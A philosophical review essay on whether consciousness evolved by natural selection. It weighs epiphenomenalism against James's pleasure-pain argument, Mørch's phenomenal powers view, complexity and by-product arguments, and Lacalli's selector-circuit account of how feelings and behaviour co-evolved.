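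Positing many universes doesn't explain why animals' experiences fit their behavior, though some people use it to solve a similar puzzle in physics, why the constants of nature allow life. They argue that living things can only find themselves in a universe that permits life. But animals able to wonder about their experiences could also exist in a universe where food tasted disgusting and they ate it anyway. God might have arranged the fit between experience and behavior. Mørch sets that explanation aside, but allows that readers who believe in God for other reasons may prefer it.

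### Lucky laws

An epiphenomenalist can appeal to a law of nature to explain why harmful things tend to hurt and beneficial things tend to feel good. Perhaps the brain processes that make animals avoid things always produce pain, and those that make animals pursue things always produce pleasure. Selection then favors brains that make animals avoid fire, and the law ensures that fire hurts. The objection is that this law seems as lucky a coincidence as the pattern it was supposed to explain.

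The philosophers William Robinson and Joseph Corabi, whose replies Mørch discusses, answer that everyone else needs a lucky law too. If pain and avoidance are different things, then "pain makes animals avoid things" is a hypothesis about what pain causes, and pain might have caused something else. This is easy to miss because the claim sounds like a truism.

Suppose feelings could affect behaviour in only two ways, both equally likely beforehand. If pain repels animals and pleasure attracts them, selection will favour animals that find fire painful. If pleasure repels and pain attracts, selection will favour animals that find fire pleasant, because the pleasure will make them run away. If we assume only that feelings affect behaviour, the probability of the actual fit is therefore one half, not the 0.9 of the earlier example.

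The fit between pain and avoidance is equally probable under epiphenomenalism. Selection favours a brain process that makes animals run from fire, and some law determines whether this process produces pain or pleasure. If the two possible laws are equally likely beforehand, the probability that it produces pain is again one half. The fit therefore doesn't change the odds between epiphenomenalism and the view that feelings have effects.

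James's defenders can make the fit nearly certain by specifying that pain repels and pleasure attracts. But epiphenomenalists can do the same by specifying that avoidance processes produce pain. Each side has then added an assumption that could easily have been false, without explaining why it is true. This reply looks decisive against the argument as James gave it.

### Does it help if pain is brain activity?

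Identity theorists also face the puzzle, although they need no law to connect pain with a brain process because they hold that pain is one. Their general claim that pain is some brain process does not imply that it is the one that makes animals avoid things. For all anyone could have predicted, that process might have been pleasure. So identity theorists have to add that pain is this particular process, much as epiphenomenalists have to add a law that this process produces pain.

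A physicalist can reply that identities are necessary. If pain is a certain process, it could not have been any other, so the probability of the fit was always 1. Corabi answers that evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis would have led someone to expect it. Mørch compares the physicalist's reply to the doctrine that everything happens by necessity. That doctrine gives every event a probability of 1, but it doesn't help anyone predict tomorrow's weather, and nobody thinks each day's weather confirms it.

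Physicalists can also repeat that identities, such as that of water and H2O, need no explanation. William Robinson objects that the identity of pain with neural activity remains puzzling in a way that the identity of water with H2O does not. Many physicalists accept that they should explain why it seems puzzling, and they usually appeal to the special way people think about their own experiences.

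Few philosophers now define "pain" as simply a state that makes creatures avoid its cause. That definition would remove the puzzle, but someone who accepted it would never have found the fit surprising.

The identity theorist therefore faces much the same puzzle as everyone else, although it is no longer really about evolution. Selection explains why burns set off the avoidance process, but not why that process feels the way it does, which is the familiar difficulty of explaining any experience in physical terms. Someone who accepts the identity on other grounds, such as simplicity, can explain the fit, but the fit gives no extra support to the identity. *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness* also concludes that the main theories of consciousness fail to explain the fit, and argues that the fit extends beyond pleasure and pain to the structure of sensations.

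### Pain that repels because it hurts

Mørch thinks James's argument can still succeed if feelings have their effects because of how they feel. On this "phenomenal powers" view, pain makes creatures try to avoid it simply because it feels bad, and pleasure attracts them because it feels good. A world in which pleasure repelled animals by feeling good would be impossible, which removes one of the two possibilities in the simple model and raises the probability of the fit from one half to nearly 1.

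Mørch supports the view with a thought experiment. Maya was born unable to feel pain and has grown up so isolated that she does not know that people avoid it. After a cure, she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks that Maya would know immediately, without watching how people react to several more injuries, that this feeling will make anyone try to escape it unless they have some other motive. The effects of most causes can't be known from a single experience. For example, nobody could tell from one experience of a heavy object how fast heavy objects fall.

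People sometimes put up with pain or seek it out, as when they clean wounds, accept punishments or enjoy painful sex. Mørch answers that another motive is responsible in each case. Pain asymbolia is a more serious threat to the phenomenal powers view, because people with this condition report pain but are not bothered by it. If their pain felt exactly like ordinary pain, the view would be false. Mørch follows the philosopher Nikola Grahek, who argued that ordinary pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, and that people with asymbolia have only the sensory part. This is plausible, as long as "unpleasant" describes how the pain feels and not just its tendency to make people avoid it.

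A sceptic might also say that Maya's confidence is merely an instinct that evolved because knowing what pain does is useful. Mørch replies that people can imagine exceptions to their other instinctive expectations. For example, they expect objects to affect each other only by contact, but can imagine one object moving another from a distance. But they cannot imagine pain attracting someone purely by how it feels. This is suggestive, but failing to imagine something is weak evidence that it is impossible, especially when it involves something as familiar as pain.

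If pain moves the body by hurting, the view also faces the exclusion argument again. Mørch doubts that physicalism can solve this problem, because nothing in physics seems to reveal its effects as plainly as pain does. Russellian monism suits the view better, but its defenders still have to explain how the inner natures of particles combine into a human pain. Whether James's argument succeeds in this form depends on whether one finds that problem easier to accept than an unexplained fit between feelings and what helps or harms the body.

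Philosophers often call this fit psychophysical harmony, and Mørch, in *Phenomenal Powers*, uses a harmony argument to support the same view of causation. The fit may not be limited to pleasure and pain. Philip Goff has argued that it would be equally lucky if conscious thoughts just happened to go with the actions they make reasonable. Wright (2024), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, defends James more directly, answering criticisms that Popper, the neurophysiologist John Eccles and William Robinson made of James's argument.

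### The argument from complexity

Biologists can often tell from an organ's complexity that it is an adaptation. An eye has a lens, an iris, a retina and muscles for focusing. Chance would be very unlikely to produce and coordinate these parts, and an eye that did nothing useful would deteriorate over generations. But biologists already know that eyes are for seeing, whereas assuming that consciousness is for something would beg the question against epiphenomenalists.

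Nichols and Grantham (2000), in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*, avoid this by starting with organs that biologists judged to be adaptations before they knew what the organs did. Sharks, for example, have small round structures in their heads called the ampullae of Lorenzini, which always connect to nerves. Researchers studied them for years before learning that they help sharks find prey buried in mud. According to the biologist John Maynard Smith, nobody in that time considered the idea that they had no function.

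Fish also have a lateral line, a system of channels and small sense organs along the body that detects currents and pressure waves. It must take energy to build, so we would expect it to disappear if it stopped being useful. That seems to have happened in some hagfish, which spend much of their time buried in clay. A related group that may burrow less has kept traces of the system.

Nichols and Grantham think that consciousness has a similar structure. When someone with a toothache looks at a vase of roses, the ache and the sight of the roses are parts of a single experience. But different kinds of information seem to reach experience through separate channels, because brain damage can block one and leave the others open. People with blindsight say that they see nothing in part of their visual field but can guess surprisingly well what is there, and their experiences of sound and touch are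 normal. There are comparable cases involving touch, hearing and colour. Nichols and Grantham infer that many channels, which take a lot of resources to build and maintain, feed into one system. They conclude that the system is probably an adaptation, and probably one for combining information from the channels. They described the system to several biologists, who agreed that they would expect it to be an adaptation.

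The argument is ingenious, but it does not refute strict epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no physical effects at all. The evidence about what patients experience comes mostly from what they say, and strict epiphenomenalists hold that consciousness has no effect even on people's reports. Nichols and Grantham acknowledge in a note that they are not addressing this view.

The complexity also may not belong to consciousness. The brain could combine the information unconsciously, with experience as a by-product of the result. Nichols and Grantham reply that a critic would have to find a second system, separate from consciousness, that does the combining. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini answer that if experience is a by-product, there need not be a system for consciousness, only one that combines information. This seems right. The channels presumably use energy, but they would use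 as much if nobody felt anything. Biologists could see the lateral line before they knew its function, but with consciousness they can observe only the processing, not whether experience adds anything to it.

Mikhalevich has a more basic doubt, which is that nobody yet has independent evidence that consciousness is complex or takes a lot of biological resources. It may seem that way because the brain processes that accompany it are complex, or because people value their own experience.

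### Consciousness as a by-product

Nichols and Grantham were responding to Flanagan and Polger, who wrote in 1995 that there were no credible explanations of why consciousness evolved. Polger and Flanagan were still unpersuaded in 2002, but they thought consciousness looks so well adapted that researchers should assume, until shown otherwise, that selection favoured it.

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini reject that assumption. They think consciousness may be either a by-product of other traits or an evolutionary accident, as blood types may be. A blood type can become common because the people who have it happen to have more children. If consciousness spread this way, some people might lack it and differ from the rest only in ways that don't affect survival.

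The paper offers three tests for a plausible by-product. It must not be so harmful overall that selection would have removed it. Biologists must have no obvious account of how it is useful and how selection produced it. And there should be some idea of what it is a by-product of. The paper suggests that consciousness may be a by-product of how complex brains are organised. Perhaps it is a law of nature that any large enough network of closely connected processors is conscious.

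Consciousness may well pass these tests, but they are not very demanding. Any adaptation would pass the test of harm. The lateral line would once have passed the test of usefulness, because for a long time nobody knew what it did. The idea that complexity produces consciousness would explain at most why animals feel something, not why burns hurt and food is pleasant. The authors claim only that their proposal deserves to be taken seriously, and they have shown that it does.

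Gutfreund (2018), in *The Mind-Evolution Problem*, doubts that any current approach fits consciousness into evolutionary theory. Selection depends on what animals do. An antelope escaping from a lion has to run fast, but if its neural circuits already account for the running, it is unclear why it should also feel terror. Calling consciousness a by-product avoids this difficulty, but biologists could then leave it out of their account of evolution without changing anything else.

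Gutfreund thinks that the identity theory does not help either, because evolution works on bodies and behaviour, regardless of whether a neural process can also be described as a feeling. But if terror is a neural process, and selection favoured that process because it made antelopes run, then selection favoured terror. Similarly, when selection favoured haemoglobin, it favoured a protein containing iron, long before anyone could describe haemoglobin chemically. Gutfreund is more convincing in saying that we cannot use evolutionary theory to identify which neural processes are feelings. For that, researchers would need to understand how experience arises from the brain, and Gutfreund concludes that strong claims about the evolution of consciousness are premature until they do.

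### When is a feeling part of an adaptation?

Evolution may have selected for valence, such as the badness of a burn, without selecting for consciousness. According to Mikhalevich, selection for valence was also selection for consciousness only if the two are parts of the same trait.

It is hard to say where one trait ends and another begins. Biologists sometimes divide an animal by its visible structure, sometimes by what selection favoured each part for, and sometimes by whatever suits their research. Mikhalevich uses the second approach, which counts two features as part of one trait if selection favoured them for the same function. Suppose a quirk of development made every feather on every bird blue. The feathers would help birds fly, but their blueness would not be part of the adaptation for flight, because feathers of another colour would work just as well.

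Mikhalevich argues that feeling might be like the blue of the feathers. Even if badness is always felt, the feeling might play no part in what valence does. Someone who thinks that selection favoured the feeling has to show that it contributed.

How hard this is depends on what the badness of a burn is. If it is a brain state that also happens to be felt, the comparison with feathers is a good one. But if badness is only a way of feeling, removing the feeling would remove the badness too, so the feeling would be more like the feather than like its colour.

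Some philosophers, including Peter Carruthers, think that valence need not be felt. Feinberg and Mallatt describe a circuit in sea slugs and their relatives that labels incoming signals as rewarding or aversive, but they suspect it has too few neurons to produce real feelings. On this view, if valence simply causes the feeling, the feeling is probably a by-product. If both help the animal to decide or learn, selection may have favoured them together. The feeling might also be an exaptation, a by-product that later acquired a use. Mikhalevich notes that this could not happen to an inert feeling, because a trait with no effects cannot acquire a use.

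Selection for consciousness would therefore refute epiphenomenalism. Strictly, it would show only that consciousness had effects in the past, since a trait can persist after it stops being useful, as the lateral line may have done in some hagfish. But nobody has shown that selection favoured consciousness without assuming that it has effects. Some researchers make this assumption openly. In a paper on animal consciousness, for example, de Weerd and Dung (2025) define its evolutionary function as the effects by which it increases fitness, and assume for the sake of argument that it has one.

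By-products of evolution can have effects, so discovering that consciousness has effects would not be enough to show that selection favoured it. To show that selection favoured pain, for example, biologists would have to identify something that pain does and give evidence that animals left more descendants because of that effect.

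## How consciousness might widen the range of behaviour

Lacalli argues for the first general function, a wider range of behaviour, from how brain circuits evolve. Roughly, the argument is that animals could have acquired the circuits behind feelings such as fear and disgust only through a long series of small improvements, each of which depended on the animals already feeling something. On this account, neither these circuits nor the behaviour they make possible would exist without consciousness.

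*Consciousness as a Product of Evolution* (Lacalli, 2021) gives the fullest version of the argument as a thought experiment, which the 2024 paper on the functions of consciousness restates briefly. Nobody has yet identified the circuits involved, so the argument rests on logic, not data.

### Circuits that select a feeling

Suppose a rabbit sees a fox and feels afraid. Much of the activity in its brain would be the same if it felt hungry instead, but some must account for its feeling fear rather than hunger. Lacalli uses the term "selector circuit" for the circuit, or pattern of activity, that directly causes an animal to have one experience rather than another. The philosophers Klein, Hohwy and Bayne call a similar idea the "difference makers" of consciousness.

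Lacalli does not say what selector circuits look like. They might consist of a few neurons or be part of a network that extends across the cortex, and either their wiring or their timing might be what matters. The argument requires only that they exist and vary, and it applies only to qualia, such as a pinprick, a musical tone or a pang of fear. Seeing a landscape is too complicated, because it has internal structure and depends on a sequence of processing steps.

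Every possible version of such a circuit can be pictured as a point on a map, which mathematicians call a configuration space. Neighbouring points differ by the smallest possible change, such as a slightly stronger connection or a slightly later pulse. Real circuits can vary in so many ways that the map would need a huge number of dimensions, but a flat map is enough to follow the argument.

Many circuits on the map evoke no experience. The circuits that evoke fear form a region, which Lacalli calls a domain, surrounded by circuits that evoke nothing. The fear domain might have ordinary fear at one end and panic at the other. Its boundary may be blurred, and it may have holes. Lacalli takes the size of each domain to be a basic fact about the physical world, so natural selection can change only which parts of the map real brains occupy.

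Young rabbits' circuits are never exact copies of their parents', because genes mutate and recombine and brains develop slightly differently. If the parents' fear circuits are near the edge of the range that produces fear, a small change may leave the offspring with no fear, or with a different feeling if a neighbouring range produces one. The same change makes little difference to circuits well inside the range. So if fear helps rabbits survive, families with circuits well inside the range will do better, and over many generations the species' fear circuits will cluster there. Having many copies of the circuit in each brain also helps, because one faulty copy then matters less.

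### Ancestral feelings

If two islands are next to each other, a small change to a circuit can turn one feeling into another. Lacalli thinks this is a sign that both feelings descend from a single ancestral experience, or "ur-quale", that combined them.

Distinct feelings could have evolved in two ways. Lacalli compares the first to a large, shallow puddle drying unevenly into several small ones. An early animal might have had a single bad feeling that mixed fear, anxiety, panic, despair and disgust, which its descendants came to feel separately. The second is like a growing tree. The ancestral feeling was narrow and definite from the start, and new feelings branched off until some were quite unlike the original.

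Lacalli (2022), in *On the origins and evolution of qualia*, considers the puddle more likely. In the tree version, the first selector circuits would have had to be very precise before selection could refine them. In the puddle version, the first animals to experience light might have had a sensation that was partly like a smell. Selection would then have removed the overlap between the two experiences, because animals that mixed up their senses did worse. The effect would have been strongest for faint signals, since an antelope only slightly worse than the rest of the herd at telling them apart may be the one that gets eaten. The separation need not have begun immediately, because one feeling could have served for both light and smell if both were only alarms.

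Some senses are more likely than others to share an ancestor. Touch and hearing both start with cells that respond to mechanical force, so their qualia may be related. Seeing light and hearing a sound have no obvious intermediate, and their receptor cells evolved separately. New qualia could also have appeared without splitting, when circuits from a distant part of the map began to work with existing ones.

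There is little evidence for any of this history. Lacalli (2026), in *The function(s) of consciousness revisited*, suggests that pain may preserve a trace of it, since pain can have both a location and an unpleasant feel. Touch and pleasure also seem linked, though perhaps only because the same stimulus often produces both.

### Why one lucky jump is so unlikely

Distance on the map is counted in small changes, and the middle of an island is many changes away from the open sea. A circuit could in principle get there in a single generation, but only through many of the right genetic changes at once, or one mutation with many precise effects on the developing brain. Lacalli calls the chance of this "vanishingly small".

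Some invented numbers show how small it might be. Suppose that a fear circuit near the shore needs ten specific genetic changes to reach the middle of the island. Each newborn has a 1 in 10,000 chance of each change, and the species has 100,000 births per generation. The chance that a newborn has all ten changes is:

(1/10,000)¹⁰ = 1/10⁴⁰

With 100,000 births per generation, the species would have to wait about 10³⁵ generations. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old, so this would be far too long even if a generation lasted one second.

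Now suppose each change helps the animal by itself. About ten newborns per generation have the first change. Even helpful mutations usually disappear by chance while they are rare, so suppose only one in fifty spreads. A successful one then appears about every five generations. If each change then takes 2,000 generations to spread through the species, all ten take about 20,000 generations, or 20,000 years for an animal that breeds once a year.

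The second route is much faster because selection preserves each change until the next one appears. Biologists explain eyes and other complex organs the same way. Changes that neither help nor harm can also spread by chance, but selection would not steer them towards the middle of the island or stop later mutations from undoing them.

Lacalli concludes that circuits moved inland "because, and only because" having consciousness was better than lacking it at every step. But this cannot explain how they reached the shore, where experience begins. Circuits in the open sea evoke no experience, so its advantages could not have favoured one of them over another.

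Lacalli (2023), in *Consciousness and its hard problems*, recognises the difficulty. Consciousness could emerge only in a brain already "on the cusp" of it, where random variation might produce a faint experience, which leaves unexplained how brains got that far. Even then, selection could not strengthen the experience unless it already affected behaviour. Lacalli therefore supposes that experience and its influence on behaviour developed together, each reinforcing the other. The 2024 paper also allows that one or a few lucky mutations might have made an existing pathway conscious, and denies only that a whole set of distinct qualia could have arisen this way. So the argument is better at explaining how feelings became precise and distinct than how the first one appeared.

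### From circuits to behaviour

An early animal with one vague bad feeling might have stopped whatever it was doing whenever the feeling came. A descendant with separate feelings of fear and disgust could run from a predator and spit out a rotten berry. Lacalli thinks changes to selector circuits widened the range of behaviour in this way over many generations, much as changes to the skeleton made new body shapes possible.

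If the preceding argument is right, precise selector circuits and the behaviours that depend on them could not have evolved unless animals had feelings that affected what they did. Lacalli concedes that this answer may seem unsatisfying because it does not explain what consciousness was first for, but he considers it more meaningful because it is more general.

The breadth of Lacalli's first general function is also a weakness, because something similar is true of any complex adaptation. An eagle's wing could evolve only through a series of simpler wings, each of them useful, so early wings made later wings possible, along with the kinds of flight that depend on them. But this doesn't explain what wings are for, because it is only a consequence of early wings having been useful. Lacalli's function is likewise a consequence of consciousness having been useful, and doesn't explain what consciousness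 was useful for.

### What the argument takes for granted

Lacalli openly assumes that consciousness was useful. According to the 2024 paper, brains could reach the new circuits only if consciousness exists "and is not epiphenomenal". The first general function therefore requires consciousness to influence behaviour, but doesn't depend on how. It would hold whether fear sharpened a rabbit's attention or slowed the rabbit down, but not if fear had no effect on its behaviour.

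The argument therefore cannot refute epiphenomenalism. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* also assumes that consciousness has a significant role in behaviour, but only as a working hypothesis, because the assumption leads to testable predictions. That is a reasonable way to do research, but it gives an epiphenomenalist no reason to change their mind.

Epiphenomenalists, such as Halligan and Oakley in *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine* (2021), can accept this account and say that selection favoured the circuits behind conscious feelings because of their effects on other neurons. On this view, a better fear circuit got the rabbit to its burrow sooner and also produced a clearer feeling of fear, but the feeling did not make the rabbit run.

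On this reading, the same circuits evolve and the same behaviours appear. The calculation with ten changes gives the same result, because it requires only that each change was useful, whatever the reason.

Biologists could not decide between the two readings by studying the shore of an island, where a circuit stops evoking fear. If feelings have effects, crossing the shore should change what the animal does, so selection should keep circuits away from it. If feelings have no effects, crossing the shore matters only if the circuit's effects on other neurons happen to change there too. But researchers would have to find the shore by asking people what they feel and noting where their answers change, and the answers can't change unless the brain activity that produces them also changes. An epiphenomenalist could then say that selection had been acting on some such change in brain activity.

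One of Lacalli's own thought experiments comes close to the epiphenomenalist's reading. The 2023 paper describes an animal with two nerve pathways that lead from the same senses to the same movement. In one pathway, a group of neurons also produces an electromagnetic field that affects other neurons, and the animal feels the field as a sensation. If the field slightly delays the movement and the delay is useful, selection will strengthen this pathway over many generations until the other one hardly matters.

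Lacalli counts the sensation as more than an epiphenomenon because it is now an essential part of a circuit that changes behaviour, but also says that neither the content nor the quality of the experience has any causal role. The field would have the same effect on the neurons whatever the experience felt like. In *Mental causation: an evolutionary perspective* (2024), Lacalli says several pathways of this kind could even share one sensation if they were far enough apart not to interfere.

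So the animal's sensation has effects only if it is identical with the field or some feature of it, as Lacalli accepts. The example shows that selection can refine a circuit that produces a feeling even when it makes no difference what the feeling is like. Lacalli thinks the quality of an experience starts to matter once animals learn from it.

### What counts as a different behaviour?

The word "range" also makes the first general function sound more substantial than it may be. Lacalli counts two behaviours as different if different mechanisms produce them, even when the outcomes are similar. Suppose one rabbit runs from a fox because it is afraid, and another runs along the same path at the same speed because of an unfelt reflex. Lacalli would count these as two different behaviours. By this standard, consciousness could widen the range of behaviour without changing what an animal outwardly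 does.

A physiologist may have good reasons to count this way, but it makes part of the conclusion true by definition. Any new conscious mechanism then adds to the range of behaviour, even if the animal can do nothing new, and so would a new unfelt reflex. The fox and natural selection are affected only by where the rabbit runs and how fast.

Consciousness may well allow animals to do things that have different results, such as running from predators and spitting out rotten berries, but the argument about selector circuits does not show this. To establish it, someone would have to show that separate feelings of fear and disgust led to actions that separate circuits without feelings could not have produced, or at least did not produce in the animals that evolved.

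In the 2023 paper, Lacalli addresses a similar objection by arguing that having both a conscious and a non-conscious pathway widens the range of behaviour if the two differ, and that if the conscious pathway evolved, it must have been an advantage at some point. Lacalli denies that this is circular and calls it a restatement of how evolution works. But if the feeling was a byproduct, only the pathway was an advantage.

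### Distinct feelings as evidence

Lacalli treats the clear differences between feelings as one piece of evidence that feelings have had effects. A burn, for example, feels different from a musical note or the smell of coffee. Lacalli's *Mental causation* calls a distinctive sensation for a particular sense "a clear indication" that the sensation influenced behaviour at some point in the past. The 2024 paper on functions also treats distinguishable feelings as a sign of causal effects.

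The reasoning is that feelings can guide behaviour only if the animal can tell them apart. Selection will therefore separate feelings if they have effects, as in the drying puddle. If they have no effects, selection does not directly influence how they feel, and an animal could survive even if light still smelled faintly of something. This resembles James's argument about pleasure and pain, but it concerns the differences between feelings rather than whether they are pleasant.

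This argument has a similar weakness. We would expect circuits for hearing and smell to differ even if nobody felt anything, because they receive signals from different organs and control different responses. If the laws of nature give different feelings to sufficiently different circuits, distinct feelings will appear whether or not they do anything. Similarly, diesel and petrol engines sound different because they work differently, and engineers did not have to design the two sounds so that drivers could tell them apart.

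As with pleasure and pain, both sides need laws linking circuits to experience. Lacalli admits that these laws might be untidy, so that a small change in a circuit might greatly change experience and a large one might not change it at all. Because nobody knows the laws, it is hard to say how distinct feelings would be if they had no effects. Their distinctness is therefore some evidence that they have influenced behaviour, but calling it a "clear indication" is too strong.

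Even better evidence of this kind would leave Velmans' question open, since Lacalli concedes that non-conscious mechanisms might have served just as well.

### Qualities that nobody feels

Polák and Marvan (2019) raise a different challenge in *How to Mitigate the Hard Problem by Adopting the Dual Theory*. They propose that the brain first forms a quality, such as the painfulness of a burn, and that a separate process then makes it conscious. Without the second process, the quality still exists but nobody feels it. Most other philosophers assume that qualities such as redness or painfulness exist in the mind only when someone is conscious of them.

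Polák and Marvan call these unfelt qualities "phenomenal", which is confusing, because the word usually refers to what an experience is like. They agree that there is nothing it is like to have an unfelt quality, so a state with such a quality is not phenomenally conscious in Block's sense.

Some researchers take seriously the idea that a mental state can keep its quality, such as a pain's painful quality, without being conscious. One reason is that someone with a long-lasting pain may be distracted from it for a while, and it makes sense to say that the pain continued unnoticed. Another is that, to find out what consciousness adds, researchers need to compare pairs of states that differ only in whether they are conscious. On the usual view no such pairs exist, because an unconscious state lacks the quality as well.

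Brain damage can cause visual neglect, which leaves a person unable to see objects in one half of the visual field. One patient with this condition looked at drawings of two houses that were identical except for flames on the neglected side of one. The patient insisted that the houses looked the same, but repeatedly preferred to live in the one that was not on fire. Polák and Marvan think that the patient's brain formed a picture of the burning house, with all its visual qualities, and that this picture guided the choice without becoming conscious.

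Polák and Marvan also point to theories of visual processing, including the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's. In his theory, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas of the brain, and later areas may then send signals back to earlier ones. They suggest that the forward sweep forms the visual qualities and the feedback makes them conscious.

None of this shows that unfelt qualities exist. The patient's brain must have registered the flames somehow, but information about fire might have been enough, without any unfelt orange. Lamme's two stages also fit the ordinary view that the quality appears only with the feedback. Polák and Marvan's best argument is that their theory is simpler. They know of no research showing that people systematically distinguish things differently with and without consciousness. If they are right, it is simpler to suppose that the same qualities are involved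 in both cases. But they admit that hardly anyone accepts their theory.

If they are right, however, Lacalli's argument may not be about consciousness. The circuits on the map might first have produced unfelt qualities. Before any animal felt anything, selection could have separated an unfelt fear from an unfelt disgust and moved the circuits for each towards the middle of its island. This would have widened the range of behaviour as much as if the qualities had been felt.

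Lacalli accepts that the argument would apply equally to unfelt qualities. Velmans' question would then become two questions, perhaps with different answers: why animals evolved these qualities, and why some of those qualities later became conscious. The argument about selector circuits would help answer only the first.

By 2026 Lacalli was taking this possibility more seriously. *The function(s) of consciousness revisited* finds no reason at present to rule out unfelt states of this kind. A non-conscious mechanism might produce exactly the same behaviour as a simple quale such as pain, and use no more energy. Lacalli also says that even a complete account of what a signal does in the brain would not tell us whether being aware of the signal does anything. Lacalli sees more hope in conscious vision and the control of gaze, because visual experience has a spatial layout that a non-conscious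 mechanism might not reproduce.

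## How consciousness might speed up changes in behaviour

Suppose stinging wasps arrive on an island where the lizards snap at anything small that moves. The lizards could come to leave wasps alone in two ways. A few might inherit a reflex to ignore yellow and black stripes, and natural selection might spread it. If that takes 2,000 generations, as in the example of the fear circuit, it would take 2,000 years in lizards that breed once a year. Alternatively, a lizard that gets stung might hold back when it sees another wasp the next day, which is about 700,000 times faster.

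The second general function Lacalli proposes for consciousness is to speed up changes in behaviour. Lacalli wrote in 2023 that without consciousness, only selection over many generations could make such a change, whereas a conscious individual can make it during its own life.

The lizard might, however, have learned about wasps unconsciously. Whether Lacalli can answer this objection depends on what an animal needs in order to change its own behaviour.

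### Acting and changing the act

Lacalli distinguishes an agent of action, which merely does something, from an agent of change, which can alter a preset sequence of actions and so produce a different outcome. Lacalli attributes agency only to agents of change. A lizard that snaps at a wasp by reflex is only an agent of action, because it cannot stop the snap once something sets it off.

Lacalli says that when selection modifies a reflex over many generations, agency resides with evolution. This is a figure of speech, since evolution has no aims. It means that individual lizards contribute to the change only by breeding or failing to breed. Consciousness is supposed to transfer agency from evolution to the individual.

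An animal that interfered with its reflexes at random would benefit only by luck. To benefit reliably, it needs information about when to intervene and what to do instead. If its genes do not supply all of this information, Lacalli argues, it must learn the rest. On this view, lizards might inherit the capacity for agency, but each would have to acquire agency by learning.

### The consciousness machine

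Lacalli imagines a machine like an old-fashioned coffee grinder to show how consciousness and behaviour might evolve together. Each turn of the wheel is one generation. The machine produces the contents of consciousness, meaning the experiences of animals in a population. In the first half of the turn, these contents influence behaviour, which affects how well the animals survive and breed. In the second half, the parents' genes build the brains of the next generation, including the selector circuits that determine which feeling an animal has. A casing separates all this from the laws of physics, which on some theories must supply an extra ingredient for experience to exist.

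Natural selection can shape the contents of consciousness only if they affect behaviour. If they don't, selection cannot favour a sharp pain over a vague ache, and however many generations pass, pain will change only by chance or as a side effect of something else. Even a slight effect on behaviour would let selection begin to shape the feeling.

This shows what Lacalli's theory requires, but it is not evidence that real brains meet the requirement. An epiphenomenalist would draw the machine with an arrow running straight from the brain circuits to behaviour, and the wheel would still turn. An input from physics to the link was optional in the 2023 machine, but by 2026 Lacalli required one to ensure that conscious sensations have effects. Requiring it makes this assumption easier to see, but gives no reason to accept it.

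A link between feelings and behaviour does not by itself give an animal agency, because evolution might have fixed in advance what each feeling does. Lacalli reports tinkering with simple circuits and finding none that would transfer agency from evolution to the animal, and concluded that the transfer requires feedback during the animal's life, in which it does something, feels the result and adjusts.

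The feelings have to come before the learning, because they guide it. Lacalli thinks that simple feelings such as pain stay the same once the brain has developed. If so, a lizard that hatches with an unusually weak sense of pain can learn to act differently, but it cannot learn to feel pain normally.

Lacalli suggests that biologists could look for this learning around birth or hatching, when young animals try out movements and experience the results. Species with conscious agency should go through such a period. But an unconscious animal might also need to practise its movements, so practice alone would not show that an animal is conscious.

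### Three grades of conscious control

In 2024 Lacalli described three ways in which consciousness might influence behaviour, each leaving less to evolution and more to the individual.

| Grade | Does the feeling have effects? | Does it matter how it feels? | What changes the behaviour? | Does the individual have agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex with a conscious component | Yes, if the feeling is a physical field that affects neurons | No | Selection, over generations | No |
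| Reflex conditioned by conscious sensation | Yes, by assumption | Yes, according to Lacalli | Repeated experience, as the brain develops | No, though experience now shapes the reflex |
| Deliberate choice using memory | Yes, by assumption | Yes | Recall of particular events, within moments | Yes |

The animal with a felt electromagnetic field in one of its two nerve pathways belongs to the first grade. In a lizard, such a field might usefully delay snapping at a wasp. The lizard can't monitor the feeling and act on it, so it doesn't matter what the field feels like.

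Lacalli's example of the second grade is a newly hatched bird whose memory does not yet work properly. It thrashes about in the nest, moving at random. Some movements are too vigorous, so it hits something hard or a nest-mate pecks it. The pain stops it from moving for a while. Bouts with many bad movements therefore end sooner, and the pauses after them last longer. Over time, the connections between neurons that produce bad movements are less active than those that produce good ones. A developing brain prunes its less active connections, so the bad movements gradually disappear, even though the nestling does not remember being pecked.

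Lacalli thinks that how the sensation feels now matters, because selection will favour whichever sensation best stops the bad movements and keeps them stopped long enough to affect pruning. On this account, pain hurts because hurting does this best. If the smell of a rose had worked better, an injured animal would experience that smell instead of pain. Lacalli speculates that a sharp pain might correspond to a strong electromagnetic wave with a narrow range of frequencies, which would drown out competing sensations and take longer to fade.

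It is hard to see why the feeling should matter here if it did not matter in the first grade. In both cases selection favours a signal for its effects on neurons. If a signal that stopped the thrashing felt like the smell of a rose, it would presumably still stop the thrashing. The feeling would matter if pain stopped the nestling *by* hurting, as Mørch's phenomenal powers view implies. But in 2023 Lacalli had asked whether pain has any such power of its own and left the question open. Lacalli also concedes that consciousness would be needed here only if pruning responded differently to conscious and non-conscious signals.

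Deliberate choice, the third grade, requires memories of particular events. A bird that has seen a predator in one tree may avoid that tree without avoiding trees in general. To do so, it has to recall the event and compare it with what it now perceives. It makes this comparison in its brain, so it does not need to meet the predator repeatedly.

Lacalli illustrates the difference between conditioning and memory with Tipper, a twelve-year-old Yorkshire terrier. Tipper's old harness required her to step forward through an opening, but a new one required her to tuck up each foreleg and hold it still. She first kept stepping, then waved her legs at random, and only gradually tucked them more often. She needed about 80 attempts over four weeks to do it smoothly. By contrast, she refused to cross a newly polished floor after slipping on it twice.

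The slow learning looks like conditioning and the fast learning like memory, although Lacalli says the harness case could involve memory too. Tipper also seemed frustrated by the harness and dejected about the floor, but watching her cannot show whether these feelings helped her learn or merely accompanied the learning.

Nobody has shown that the first two grades exist. Lacalli finds some circumstantial support for the second in babies, who show signs of experience but form no lasting memories of events. The grades may not have evolved in order. Early vertebrates already had counterparts of the hippocampus and amygdala, brain structures involved in memory, so deliberate choice could have come before conscious conditioning. In *Animal consciousness*, Laurenzi, Raffone and Ehret (2025) summarise Lacalli's work and instead emphasise the possibility that conscious experience came before full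 individual agency.

### If a feeling is a field

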